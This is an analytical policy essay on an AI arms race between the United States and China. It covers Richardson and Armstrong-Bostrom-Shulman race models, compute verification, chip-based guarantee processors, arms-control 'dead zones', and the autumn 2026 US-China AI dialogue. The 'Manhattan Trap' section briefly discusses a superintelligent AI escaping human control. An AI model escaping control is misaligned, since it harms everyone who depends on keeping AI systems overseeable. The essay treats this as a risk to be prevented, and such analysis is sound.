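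*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) proves that slow reactions can destabilise a race that would otherwise settle. In its model, a country responds late both to its rival and to its own costs, because it takes time to gather intelligence, hold debates and build factories. With the numbers from the stable example, the race settles only if the delay is shorter than about 2.6 years. With a longer delay, each side responds to outdated conditions, and the levels swing ever more widely. If both countries responded twice as strongly to everything, the limit would fall to 1.3 years. Large data centres often take a year or two to build, so two governments that reacted very strongly to each other's construction plans could plausibly exceed the limit.

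The evidence for the model is weaker than its fame suggests. Richardson tested it on the military spending of the two European alliances before 1914 and took the exponential growth in that spending as support. Smith reports that most surveys of later work find only limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted the model better than most between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson himself warned that treating nations this way was a caricature.

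The equations are still a good way to find out what a stable AI race would require. But they assume that each country builds because the other does, that the race has no finish line, and that each side can count what the other has, and all three assumptions are doubtful for AI.

### Rival or market

Suppose neither country reacts to the other, so k and l are zero, and a and b are −0.1, meaning that what a country already has helps it build more. Each side then has 32 units after one year, 93 after five and 211 after ten. The runaway race above produced the same figures, so an analyst who saw only the totals could not tell the two races apart. But they need different remedies. Reassurance that cut the reaction terms to 0.2 would stop the earlier race at 50 units but have no effect on this one.

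Smith describes this as a well-known problem in the study of military arms races, where the alternative explanation is usually an arms industry that drives its own growth. The problem is worse for AI because a data centre can earn enough to pay for the next one, while a missile earns nothing, and because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The restraining terms in Richardson's equations may therefore be weak or even negative, which would speed up the buildup. If both sides' terms are negative, his stability condition is no longer a valid test, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Shortages of electricity, chips and patient investors still slow everybody down, but they have little to do with fear of a rival's arsenal.

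Companies would race each other even if China did not exist. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that each choose how much of their compute to spend on making their models more capable. Reaching more capable AI earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them would ruin all three. In the model, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, whereas they would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff.

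Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies put half their compute into research, and then asked what could make them do it. Impatience and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger it creates together supplied less than a tenth of the necessary incentive, so the contest for the prize had to supply the rest. If the whole period lasted less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, would reproduce the assumed behaviour. The model assumes this behaviour and does not prove it, so the 69 months is an illustration rather than a forecast. But if commercial rivalry is even roughly this strong, much of the race would continue even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other completely.

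Adding competitors makes a race worse. In Gan's model, each company races harder when there are more of them. Similarly, in Richardson's equations, three countries can race without limit even if any two of them would settle. For example, a pair with restraint terms of 0.4 and reaction terms of 0.25 is stable, but in a group of three, each country reacts to two rivals, so its combined reaction of 0.5 exceeds its restraint of 0.4.

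Nobody has measured how much AI spending is a response to foreign rivals. Most of the American money comes from companies that hope to sell something, and most of it would probably be spent anyway. Rivalry with China may affect regulation more than spending. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. If that argument succeeds, fear of China speeds up American AI development without increasing spending.

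### Whether China is racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say a country is racing if its main aim in frontier AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everybody else's. By this fairly strict definition, they thought no race to AGI was under way.

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found it "far from clear" that the United States and China were racing. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people associated with the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a China bent on winning such a race. The US government has also been inconsistent,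 repeatedly loosening its export controls and now letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Some evidence, mostly American, points the other way. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and Donald Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. China's public behaviour is also weak evidence about a secret programme, since a government with one would presumably keep quiet about it. On balance, both countries are competing hard. The United States is seeking a general technological lead, and an influential group there wants to race for AGI in particular. China is not visibly trying to reach AGI first.

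The belief that China is racing may still help make it true. In the stable example, both countries settle at 50 units. If the first country believes its rival has 50% more than it really does, its reaction term is in effect 0.3 rather than 0.2, and it settles at 70. The second country makes no mistake, but it now faces a stronger rival and settles at 60, a fifth more than it would have without the first country's overestimate. Rendall and colleagues similarly worry that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold.

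### If the race has a finish line

Arms races usually lack the finish line that athletes have, as the historian Joseph Maiolo has pointed out. The countries in Richardson's model can reach stable levels of arms because neither is about to win. But people who want to race to AGI imagine a point after which the loser can no longer recover. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race in the proper sense needs such a goal, noting that "there is no GDP race". The only plausible finish line they find for AI is a decisive advantage. If AI never provides one, countries that come second may catch up.

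In a race with a finish line, how much safety each side gives up to get there first matters far more than the level of forces at which both would stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) is the best-known model of this tradeoff between safety and speed.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

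If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth se to the team. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), and if µ/(en) is more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

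For teams that know their own capability, or everybody's, the formulas are longer. They give these chances of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

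The race is safer here when there is less enmity between teams, when fewer teams compete, and when skill matters more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, it is safest when no team knows its own or its rivals' progress, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to drop its precautions.

Schelling's example of the two missile forces gave the opposite result, with each side building without limit because it could not see what the other had. Each result is right for its own case, because countries that only want to be safe can relax once they see that the other has stopped, while countries racing to finish first speed up when they see that they are level. So whether inspections would calm an AI race depends on whether the governments believe there is a finish line, which inspectors cannot settle for them. The model does leave out other ways the teams might use their information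 besides cutting corners, such as agreeing to slow down or checking each other's precautions.

Being ahead also matters less if nobody knows what building superintelligence will require. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. It gives the frontrunner's chance of winning when both sides pause as 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. A lead of 1 gives a 99% chance if σ is 0.2, 73% if it is 1 and only 55% if it is 5. A country's lead in today's methods may therefore help it very little if superintelligence needs different ones.

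### Counting chips and missing methods

Outsiders can estimate the compute in large data centres fairly well, as Epoch AI's rankings show. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, argues that even exact knowledge of where the chips are would not be enough, because a country may control chips in somebody else's data centre, the same chips can do very different kinds of work, and better methods get more out of each chip.

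The last of these is the most awkward for arms control. Suppose a treaty caps each country's compute at 100 and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Each country can then reach an effective compute of 300 after one year and 900 after two without breaking the treaty. To keep it at 100, the cap would have to fall to about 33 after one year and 11 after two, and both countries would have to keep switching off chips they had paid for.

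Comparing two countries is no easier. If each has 100 units of compute, and the rival's methods could be anywhere from a third to three times as efficient as the first country's, the rival's effective compute could be anywhere from 33 to 300 units, a ninefold range.

A cautious government will plan for the top of that range, which can destabilize the race. In the stable example, both countries had reaction terms of 0.2. If each now assumes that the other has three times the strength estimated from its chips, the reaction terms become 0.6. Their product is then 0.36, which exceeds the restraint terms' product of 0.16. A race that would have settled at 50 units each now grows without limit, though neither side has become more hostile. With these numbers, the race stays stable only if both governments overestimate each other by less than a factor of two.

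Restricting research compute may also slow progress less than expected. In Gan's model, a company that cuts the share of its compute going to research from 50% to 25% takes 22 months instead of 18. The model assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, and that the company's total compute doubles every six months, so it soon regains much of the research compute it gave up. A cap on total compute would prevent that recovery, but halving research compute would still reduce the pace by less than half.

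### What current figures measure

The tripling is a round number, and recent estimates don't offer a straightforward replacement. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

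Epoch AI's estimate is about the cost of using models that already exist, which can fall because of cheaper chips or lower prices as well as better methods. It does not show how much compute a developer needs to train a better model, so we can't put 13 into the treaty example and conclude that a cap of 100 allows 1,300 a year later. The estimate still matters to an arms race because, if part of the fall comes from models that need less computation, a country can run many more copies of a system of given ability on the chips it already has. A cap that held back new models might then do little to limit the use of old ones in hacking or intelligence work.

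METR's estimate measures training progress more directly. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) calculates that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the compute and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown. More chips alone are therefore unlikely to explain the acceleration, and better methods probably account for much of it.

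It is hard to say how much, because loss falling seven times faster does not mean that efficiency is growing seven times faster, and one company's record cannot show what its competitors have done. But the dates should worry anyone who wants to verify a treaty, because the trend changed early in the year and outsiders could not measure the change until OpenAI chose to publish the data in late November.

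### Advances that outsiders could not count

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the encryption used on the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) does not name the algorithms or describe the methods, but it says that the public is in no immediate danger and that the newer American post-quantum standards are unaffected.

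A foreign government could not have foreseen this discovery by counting chips. The companies told the US government first, and The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid after an American briefing. A government without such a briefing knows that American developers can do something important to encryption, but it has to guess what they can do and how long they have been able to do it, and it would be natural to guess high.

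More reassuringly, two companies made the discovery separately, so the ability seems to come from reaching a certain level of capability rather than from a single lucky idea. A Chinese developer that reached the same level might find the same flaws, so an American monopoly on them may not last long.

The models themselves are hidden in the same way. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Observers abroad can't tell whether a company is withholding a model because it is dangerous or to preserve a lead, so caution by American companies could make Chinese officials more anxious than a release would.

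### The dead zone

Governments that want to inspect each other's programmes might still refuse to let inspectors into their own. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Their argument depends on whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces.

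If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to rule out cheating. If the technology is widely used, a close look also reveals much that has nothing to do with the treaty. Nuclear technology was fairly easy on both counts. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one who examined a leading AI model closely enough to know what it was for might learn about its training data, its algorithms and the weapons that used it. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the security risk of such openness would outweigh the benefit of restraint, even for governments that would both like to stop racing.

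They do think governments can sometimes make the military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, for reasons unrelated to arms control, the missiles sat in hardened underground silos while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, which made the two easy to distinguish.

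For AI, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry recognisable marks, such as digital watermarks or special chips. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of valuable markets. The cartel would also make compliance a condition of sharing military AI with other countries.

Watermarks might help with drones and missiles that use AI, which Vaynman and Volpe mostly have in mind, but they would do much less about the race to AGI. A watermark identifies only the systems a government admits are military, and a government that wanted to cheat would leave it off. The general-purpose model that worries a rival most may belong to a private company and have no military marking because it is not yet a military system. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that breakthroughs will be fairly visible and that no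 major power will get far ahead of the others. The advances of late 2026 make the first assumption look optimistic.

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control is unlikely to work for AI in general, but they place superintelligence outside the dead zone for as long as it does not exist. An attempt to build it would need the very largest data centres, which are easy to recognise, and no economy depends on it because nobody has it yet.

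They are probably right about the data centres but too hopeful about the projects inside them. They acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make a project harder to recognise. More immediately, ordinary commercial development is turning into the thing they want to control. Anthropic, for example, was using AI to speed up its research while selling models to customers. An inspector would have to separate a superintelligence project from the company's normal business, which is again the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe.

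### Whether a faster race would be safer

If outsiders cannot see what is going on, one response is to shorten the uncertain period before AGI, as Sarah Kreps recommends in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI exists, she expects it could help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and so prevent some mistakes.

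She wants more than speed, and she assumes that governments and leading companies can observe benchmark results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress. She admits that a country may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up and its rival does not, but she thinks that even rivals have an interest in avoiding a catastrophic misunderstanding.

Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners. Companies sometimes used to hold a finished model back for many months, but now they often give outside testers a few days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before anyone can stop them. The Cold War balance took decades of diplomacy to build, whereas relative positions in AI can change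 within weeks.

Part of the disagreement is about dates. Kreps wrote in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Suppose the risk of a disastrous misjudgement is 0.5% a month at a moderate pace and 2% a month in a fast race. The total risk is then 70% over twenty years at the moderate pace and 38% over two years of fast racing, so Kreps would be right to hurry. But if reaching AGI at the moderate pace would take only four years, the total risk at that pace is 21%, and hurrying nearly doubles it.

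Recent progress makes the second comparison more relevant. It also weakens her case because the fastest advances of 2026 happened inside companies and became public late, so faster progress does not seem to bring more openness. Extra time may prolong the ambiguity, but researchers can also use it to work on safety. In Gan's model, one year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. That figure rests on the model's assumptions rather than on measurement, but Kreps gives such work almost no weight in her argument.

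### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. Its supporters assume that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, a rival will see the project as a threat to its survival and may go to war to stop it.

A country could race without much risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or expected to win themselves. The argument for racing assumes that rivals do understand the stakes, and a project of the necessary scale would be very hard to keep secret. If rivals expect to win, the race is close, victory is far from certain, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

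Even without a war, an AI that could overpower a nuclear state would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman think loss of control is most likely during the kind of sudden leap that a decisive advantage requires. If the AI stayed under control, a few people would command a force that no court or legislature could resist, so an American victory won in the name of liberal democracy might end liberal democracy in the United States.

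They conclude that the race is a problem of trust, like the stag hunt described earlier. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one country races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. They therefore think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

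That conclusion depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, each country would need to be more than 50% confident in the other. A government that doubted the dangers, or expected to lose a slow competition, might well put the figure that low. The argument may also fit the present poorly, because it works best when both governments believe in a decisive advantage. If many Chinese officials do not, Beijing has less reason to fear an American project and also less reason to sign a treaty against it. The pressure to race would come later, when they changed their minds, perhaps with an American project already close to success.

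### Where a race could still settle

The competition over chips and data centres is the part that most resembles Richardson's arms race, because each side can notice a large expansion by the other. Commercial demand would keep both countries building even if neither feared the other, so they probably could not settle at a fixed level like the 50 units in the example. The two governments could more realistically aim for a ratio both can tolerate, or a limit on how fast the total grows.

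Such a ratio would be useful only if methods spread. Suppose that efficiency triples every year and the follower learns each new method seven months late, which is about the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones. With equal chips, the leader then has 1.9 times the follower's effective compute, just within the twofold gap that each side could tolerate in Schelling's example. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, the same lag would give the leader 3.8 times the follower's effective compute. Equal numbers of chips can therefore reassure both sides while methods improve slowly or spread quickly, but they become less reassuring as research accelerates in secret.

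For algorithms, one can ask whether a government speeds up because its rival has, but it makes little sense to ask at what level the race will settle. There is no stock to count, a better method costs almost nothing to keep, and a country cannot destroy what its researchers know. A government might respond to a foreign breakthrough by loosening safety rules, moving research into secret sites, or taking chips away from commercial customers. Some of these reactions are visible from outside, and they are better evidence of an unstable race than the size of any budget.

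Self-sustaining acceleration would remove even that test, because a country whose AI improves itself can keep accelerating without a rival. A promise from Beijing also would not slow an American company racing a competitor in San Francisco. Reassurance can only remove the part of the race that comes from fear. To stop the rest, each government would have to restrain its own developers.

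## Choosing measures that make the race more stable

Even if neither government restrains its own developers, both can make an attack less likely. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, describes three strategies. A country can protect its AI programme so that an attack would probably fail. It can also threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure its rival so that leaving the programme alone looks better than attacking it.

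### Protect, threaten, reassure

Protection includes active defences, concealment, hardening and spare capacity, some of it perhaps in allied countries. These measures don't depend on a rival believing any promise. Mueller also counts attacks on a rival's offensive weapons as protection, because they reduce the damage it can do. He warns that such attacks could start a major war, and they would make the race less stable.

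Threats can be cheaper, particularly for a country that already maintains large armed forces for other reasons, but the rival has to believe them. A leader can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon, or put data centres near civilians so that bombing them looks more likely to cause escalation. Neither measure does much to deter a saboteur who expects to stay anonymous, which is one reason Mueller thinks being able to trace covert attacks is desirable under any strategy.

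Reassurance aims to improve what a rival expects to happen if it doesn't attack. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders found the alternative intolerable, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AGI race might feel much the same. The United States could offer joint development between American and Chinese firms, be more open about its plans, or even deliberately leave its data centres exposed to attack. Mueller cautions that reputations change slowly and that rivals believe actions over words. Rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well and stop when it doesn't.

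In Ellsberg's formula, reassurance raises W, the value of peace. For the government in the earlier example that faced a vulnerable rival and a bad peace, raising W from −15 to −5 lifts the threshold for striking from 6% to 16%. That is still alarmingly low, so reassurance can't replace survivable forces.

### Nine measures judged by three tests

| Measure | First-strike stability | Crisis stability | Arms-race stability |
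|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening and dispersing data centres | Better: an attack gains less | Better if done early, because the victim can afford to wait; worse in mid-crisis, when it looks like preparation for war | Mixed: less fear of attack, but the rival may see a bid for dominance |
| Siting them away from cities | Slightly worse: a strike kills fewer people, so it is easier to order | Better: a strike is less likely to escalate to nuclear war | No real effect |
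| Stated red lines | Little effect on what an attack would gain | Better if both sides can see a violation; otherwise worse | Weak: a rival can build right up to the line |
| Mutual pledges not to attack | Little effect: the means of attack remain | Slightly better, and more so after years of compliance | Slightly better: less reason to hide or duplicate sites |
| Crisis hotlines | No effect | Better, if the callers can offer evidence | No effect |
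| Declared and monitored compute | Worse: the rival gets a target list | Better: fewer false alarms | Better for chips, little help with methods |
| Limits enforced in the chips | Better if they block dangerous training; much worse if a rival can switch the chips off | Better: quick answers to suspicions | Better once most chips have them |
| Shared benefits | Little effect on forces | Better: peace is worth more | Better because losing costs less, though shared technology strengthens the rival |
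| Agreed slowdown | Little effect by itself | Better while it lasts; dangerous if it breaks down | Best of all, if both sides can verify it |

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centres in remote locations, so that an attack on one would not endanger a city. But putting data centres near civilians could make a threat to retaliate more credible. Remote sites seem the better choice, because they make the worst outcome less likely and weaken the defender's deterrence only slightly.

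A red line is easier to set for attacks than for research, since both sides would notice a burning data centre. But Mueller points out that an opponent facing a precise line knows how far it can safely go, while a vaguer threat might make it stop sooner. Leaders also dislike binding themselves, and in the past decade American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats.

Pledges not to attack have a good precedent. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992, including in years when their forces fought. The agreement doesn't provide for inspections, and perhaps neither country was planning such an attack, so it is hard to say how much it achieved. But it shows that bitter rivals can maintain a narrow agreement for decades.

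A hotline helps only if the other side answers it and can say something convincing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A bare denial doesn't help either, because a guilty government would also deny everything. In the earlier example, two worrying reports raised to 39% a government's estimate of the probability that its rival was about to use a decisive AI system. If the rival then offers to show visitors round the suspicious site, and 90% of innocent governments but only 30% of guilty ones would make that offer, the estimate falls to about 18%. That is just below the 20% threshold for a government whose rival is vulnerable.

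An agreed slowdown gives both sides more time to make AI safe and to check on each other. But if it limits training and not chips, a breakdown would become more dangerous the longer the slowdown lasted. If both countries paused large training runs for two years while their compute kept doubling every seven months, each would end the pause with about 11 times as much compute, and the first to break the agreement could then advance much faster than before.

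### Where the measures conflict

Hiding compute protects it from attack, but it also stops a rival from checking how much there is. The superpowers faced this problem with missiles. Their 1972 agreements barred them from deliberately concealing forces in ways that defeated verification, yet a missile whose position the enemy knows is a target. The Carter administration's answer was to move 200 MX missiles secretly among 4,600 shelters, with openings in the roofs so that Soviet satellites could confirm the total from time to time. Soviet planners would have known how many missiles there were without knowing where they were. (Ronald Reagan cancelled the scheme in 1981.)

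Nobody can shuffle data centres like this. But if chips had a built-in way to verify how many there were and what they were being used for, a government might achieve something similar by reporting its total without revealing which building each chip was in. The largest sites would still be easy to find.

Declaring compute has the opposite drawback. It reduces the fear that drives each side to build more, but it also gives a rival a list of targets. How much this matters depends on what the rival already knows. Epoch AI publishes the locations and estimated power of the largest American sites, so an official list would add little. Less is public about China's sites, so Beijing would probably give up more by signing. An agreement that requires the same disclosures from both sides might need to compensate China in some other way.

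Hardening is difficult to reconcile with deterrence by sabotage, on which MAIM depends. In the earlier example, a covert attack with a 20% chance of success was worthwhile once the rival had more than a 25% chance of winning the race. If better security cut the attack's chance of success to 10%, the rival's chance of winning would have to exceed 50%, and at 5% the attack would never be worthwhile. Supporters of MAIM would regard that as a loss, because rivals find threats of covert attack the easiest to believe.

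A country could compromise by protecting its sites against hackers and saboteurs but not against missiles. Its rival could still launch a missile strike as a last resort, but would be very reluctant to do so. The rival would lose the easier options, hacking and sabotage, which it might otherwise try on weak evidence. This compromise seems good because false alarms are one of the main dangers in any policy of sabotage.

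Mueller notes two further conflicts. Sharing technology may make a rival less hostile, but it also makes the rival more capable of attacking. And a country that can carry out its threats of punishment can also attack without provocation, so its preparations may frighten a rival that has done nothing wrong. However, many resilience measures threaten nobody, and the ability to trace attacks works well with all three of his strategies. Governments could start with these before settling the harder choices, although American companies may resist paying for resilience they don't think they need.

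### Limits enforced in the chips

Inspectors may be able to count chips, but they can't easily tell what the chips are doing without seeing secrets. Hardware-enabled guarantees are a proposed solution. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on the idea, describes a small "guarantee processor" that would sit beside an AI chip in a sealed enclosure. Inspectors could use it to verify claims about what the chip had done. They could also verify claims about what the chip would do in future, because the processor could block work that broke an agreed rule. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would disable itself.

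A government might use such chips to assure its rival that none of them had been used in a training run above a certain size, and that none would be until both sides changed the rule. In principle, the rival could check this without seeing the model, its training data or its code. That would avoid much of the exposure that Vaynman and Volpe think makes AI so hard to inspect.

The rival would first have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a hostile designer might hide a similar flaw in a guarantee processor. The two blocs could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each could make its own processor to the same specification, and every device would contain both and lock if their outputs differed. Using two processors might raise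 the extra expense from around 5% to 10%. Each bloc could also build the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open.

Letting one bloc build the processors that govern the other's chips would be risky, because the builder might leave itself a way to restrict them. A hidden switch that turned off all the rival's chips at once would be the worst flaw the system could have for first-strike stability. The builder could use it to attack the rival's whole AI programme without bloodshed, and dispersing the data centres would not protect it.

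Factories would need continuous oversight too. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, resident inspectors from each bloc, tamper-evident packaging and thorough tests on a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If n devices are compromised and a share p of all devices is tested, the chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At that rate, the chance is about 10% with 100 compromised devices, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. Sampling would therefore probably catch a government that was equipping a large secret data centre. It would do very little to protect a powerful model from theft, because one compromised device may be enough to extract it.

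Chips made before the system started are another gap. If total compute doubled every seven months and every new chip carried a guarantee processor from now on, the system would cover about 94% of all compute after 28 months. The remaining 6% would equal all the compute that exists today. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, these old chips could by then do about 13 times as much as they can now. An agreement would have to require that they be registered or retired.

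Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could spread relatively quickly, but one with very high assurance would take longer. If AI able to replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the most trustworthy version may come too late to help when it matters most. Governments would then have to start with imperfect devices and limit the consequences of a false reading.

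### What Washington and Beijing agreed in autumn 2026

No arrangement between the United States and China goes nearly that far. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held their first AI dialogue just before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, while Donald Trump was rejecting such guardrails in public.

After the visit, the United States and China announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes the White House's terms. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the title does not imply that the talks concern only superintelligence in the usual sense. *Urgent* (2026), a brief announcement by the Chinese state news agency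 Xinhua, confirms both the dialogue and the channel. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but quoted a Beijing analyst who saw an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders' personal relationship.

Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. American and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2–3 November for their annual talks on crisis communication, which Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) describes as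 a discussion of practical ways to reduce risk. The memorandum was progressing slowly. Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that blamed the slow progress on disagreements within the US administration.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

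China's version is vaguer. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions no agreement about military decisions. By contrast, when Xi and Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments reported it. The Shenzhen understanding may be real, but so far the evidence for it comes from only one side.

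Xiong also reports that the two governments will draw up a plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In the Chinese account, this phrase describes the whole relationship, in a discussion that also covered trade, drugs, online fraud and Taiwan. An American strategist might mistake it for arms-control language.

These steps don't improve first-strike stability, because they don't change either side's forces or data centres. They could improve crisis stability, though. A working channel might correct a false alarm, and keeping humans in charge would reduce the danger of automated systems escalating faster than anyone could stop them. But an outsider can't check whether a human is involved, and an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds might technically meet the requirement.

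The arms race continued. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. He may be right, since the Cold War hotline also coexisted with a rapid build-up of missiles. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the APEC meeting itself, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

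### A worked case: declaring every large training site

Suppose the two governments went further and agreed to declare every site with at least 100 megawatts of power for AI. Twice a year, each would tell the other each site's location, power capacity and number of chips. Visiting inspectors could count chips and read electricity meters but not examine software. Each government would also promise not to attack the sites on the other's list. Undeclared sites would not have this protection, so both governments would have a reason to declare every site.

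The agreement mainly addresses one of the five acts that might count as a first strike: an attack on the AI programme. It might give an early hint of an intelligence explosion if a country suddenly expanded its sites, but if the explosion ran on existing chips, inspectors measuring electricity use would see nothing unusual. The agreement would not reveal a disarming cyber weapon. It would not affect either country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so both would still have their strongest protection against a large attack if the agreement failed.

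The agreement would make the programmes somewhat less survivable. Suppose 60% of a country's AI compute is in large sites, its rival already knows where four-fifths of that is, and an attack destroys 90% of whatever the rival can find. About 57% of the country's compute survives without the agreement, and 46% survives with it, because the rival then knows where all the large sites are. The country could offset this by arranging in advance to borrow chips from small sites. It should do so before signing, because a sudden increase in protective work afterwards might look like preparation to break the agreement.

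Inspections would probably make a crisis less dangerous. In the earlier example of yearly reviews, the two governments had a 40% chance of at least one false alarm within five years. If inspections cut the chance of a false alarm per review from 5% to 2%, the five-year chance would fall to about 18%. Inspections would also create new grounds for alarm, such as a delayed visit or a miscount, so the two sides would need an agreed way to question a declaration before either accused the other of cheating. They might be able to use the new incident channel for this, if it were staffed.

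The pledge would rule out sabotage of declared sites, even if one of them seemed close to producing something terrifying. A government that believed in MAIM might therefore refuse to sign, or sign and keep its attack plans. To address this, the pledge could let either side suspend it after a warning period of, say, 90 days. That would preserve some of the threat of sabotage, but the warning might lead the other side to rush to finish the project or move it.

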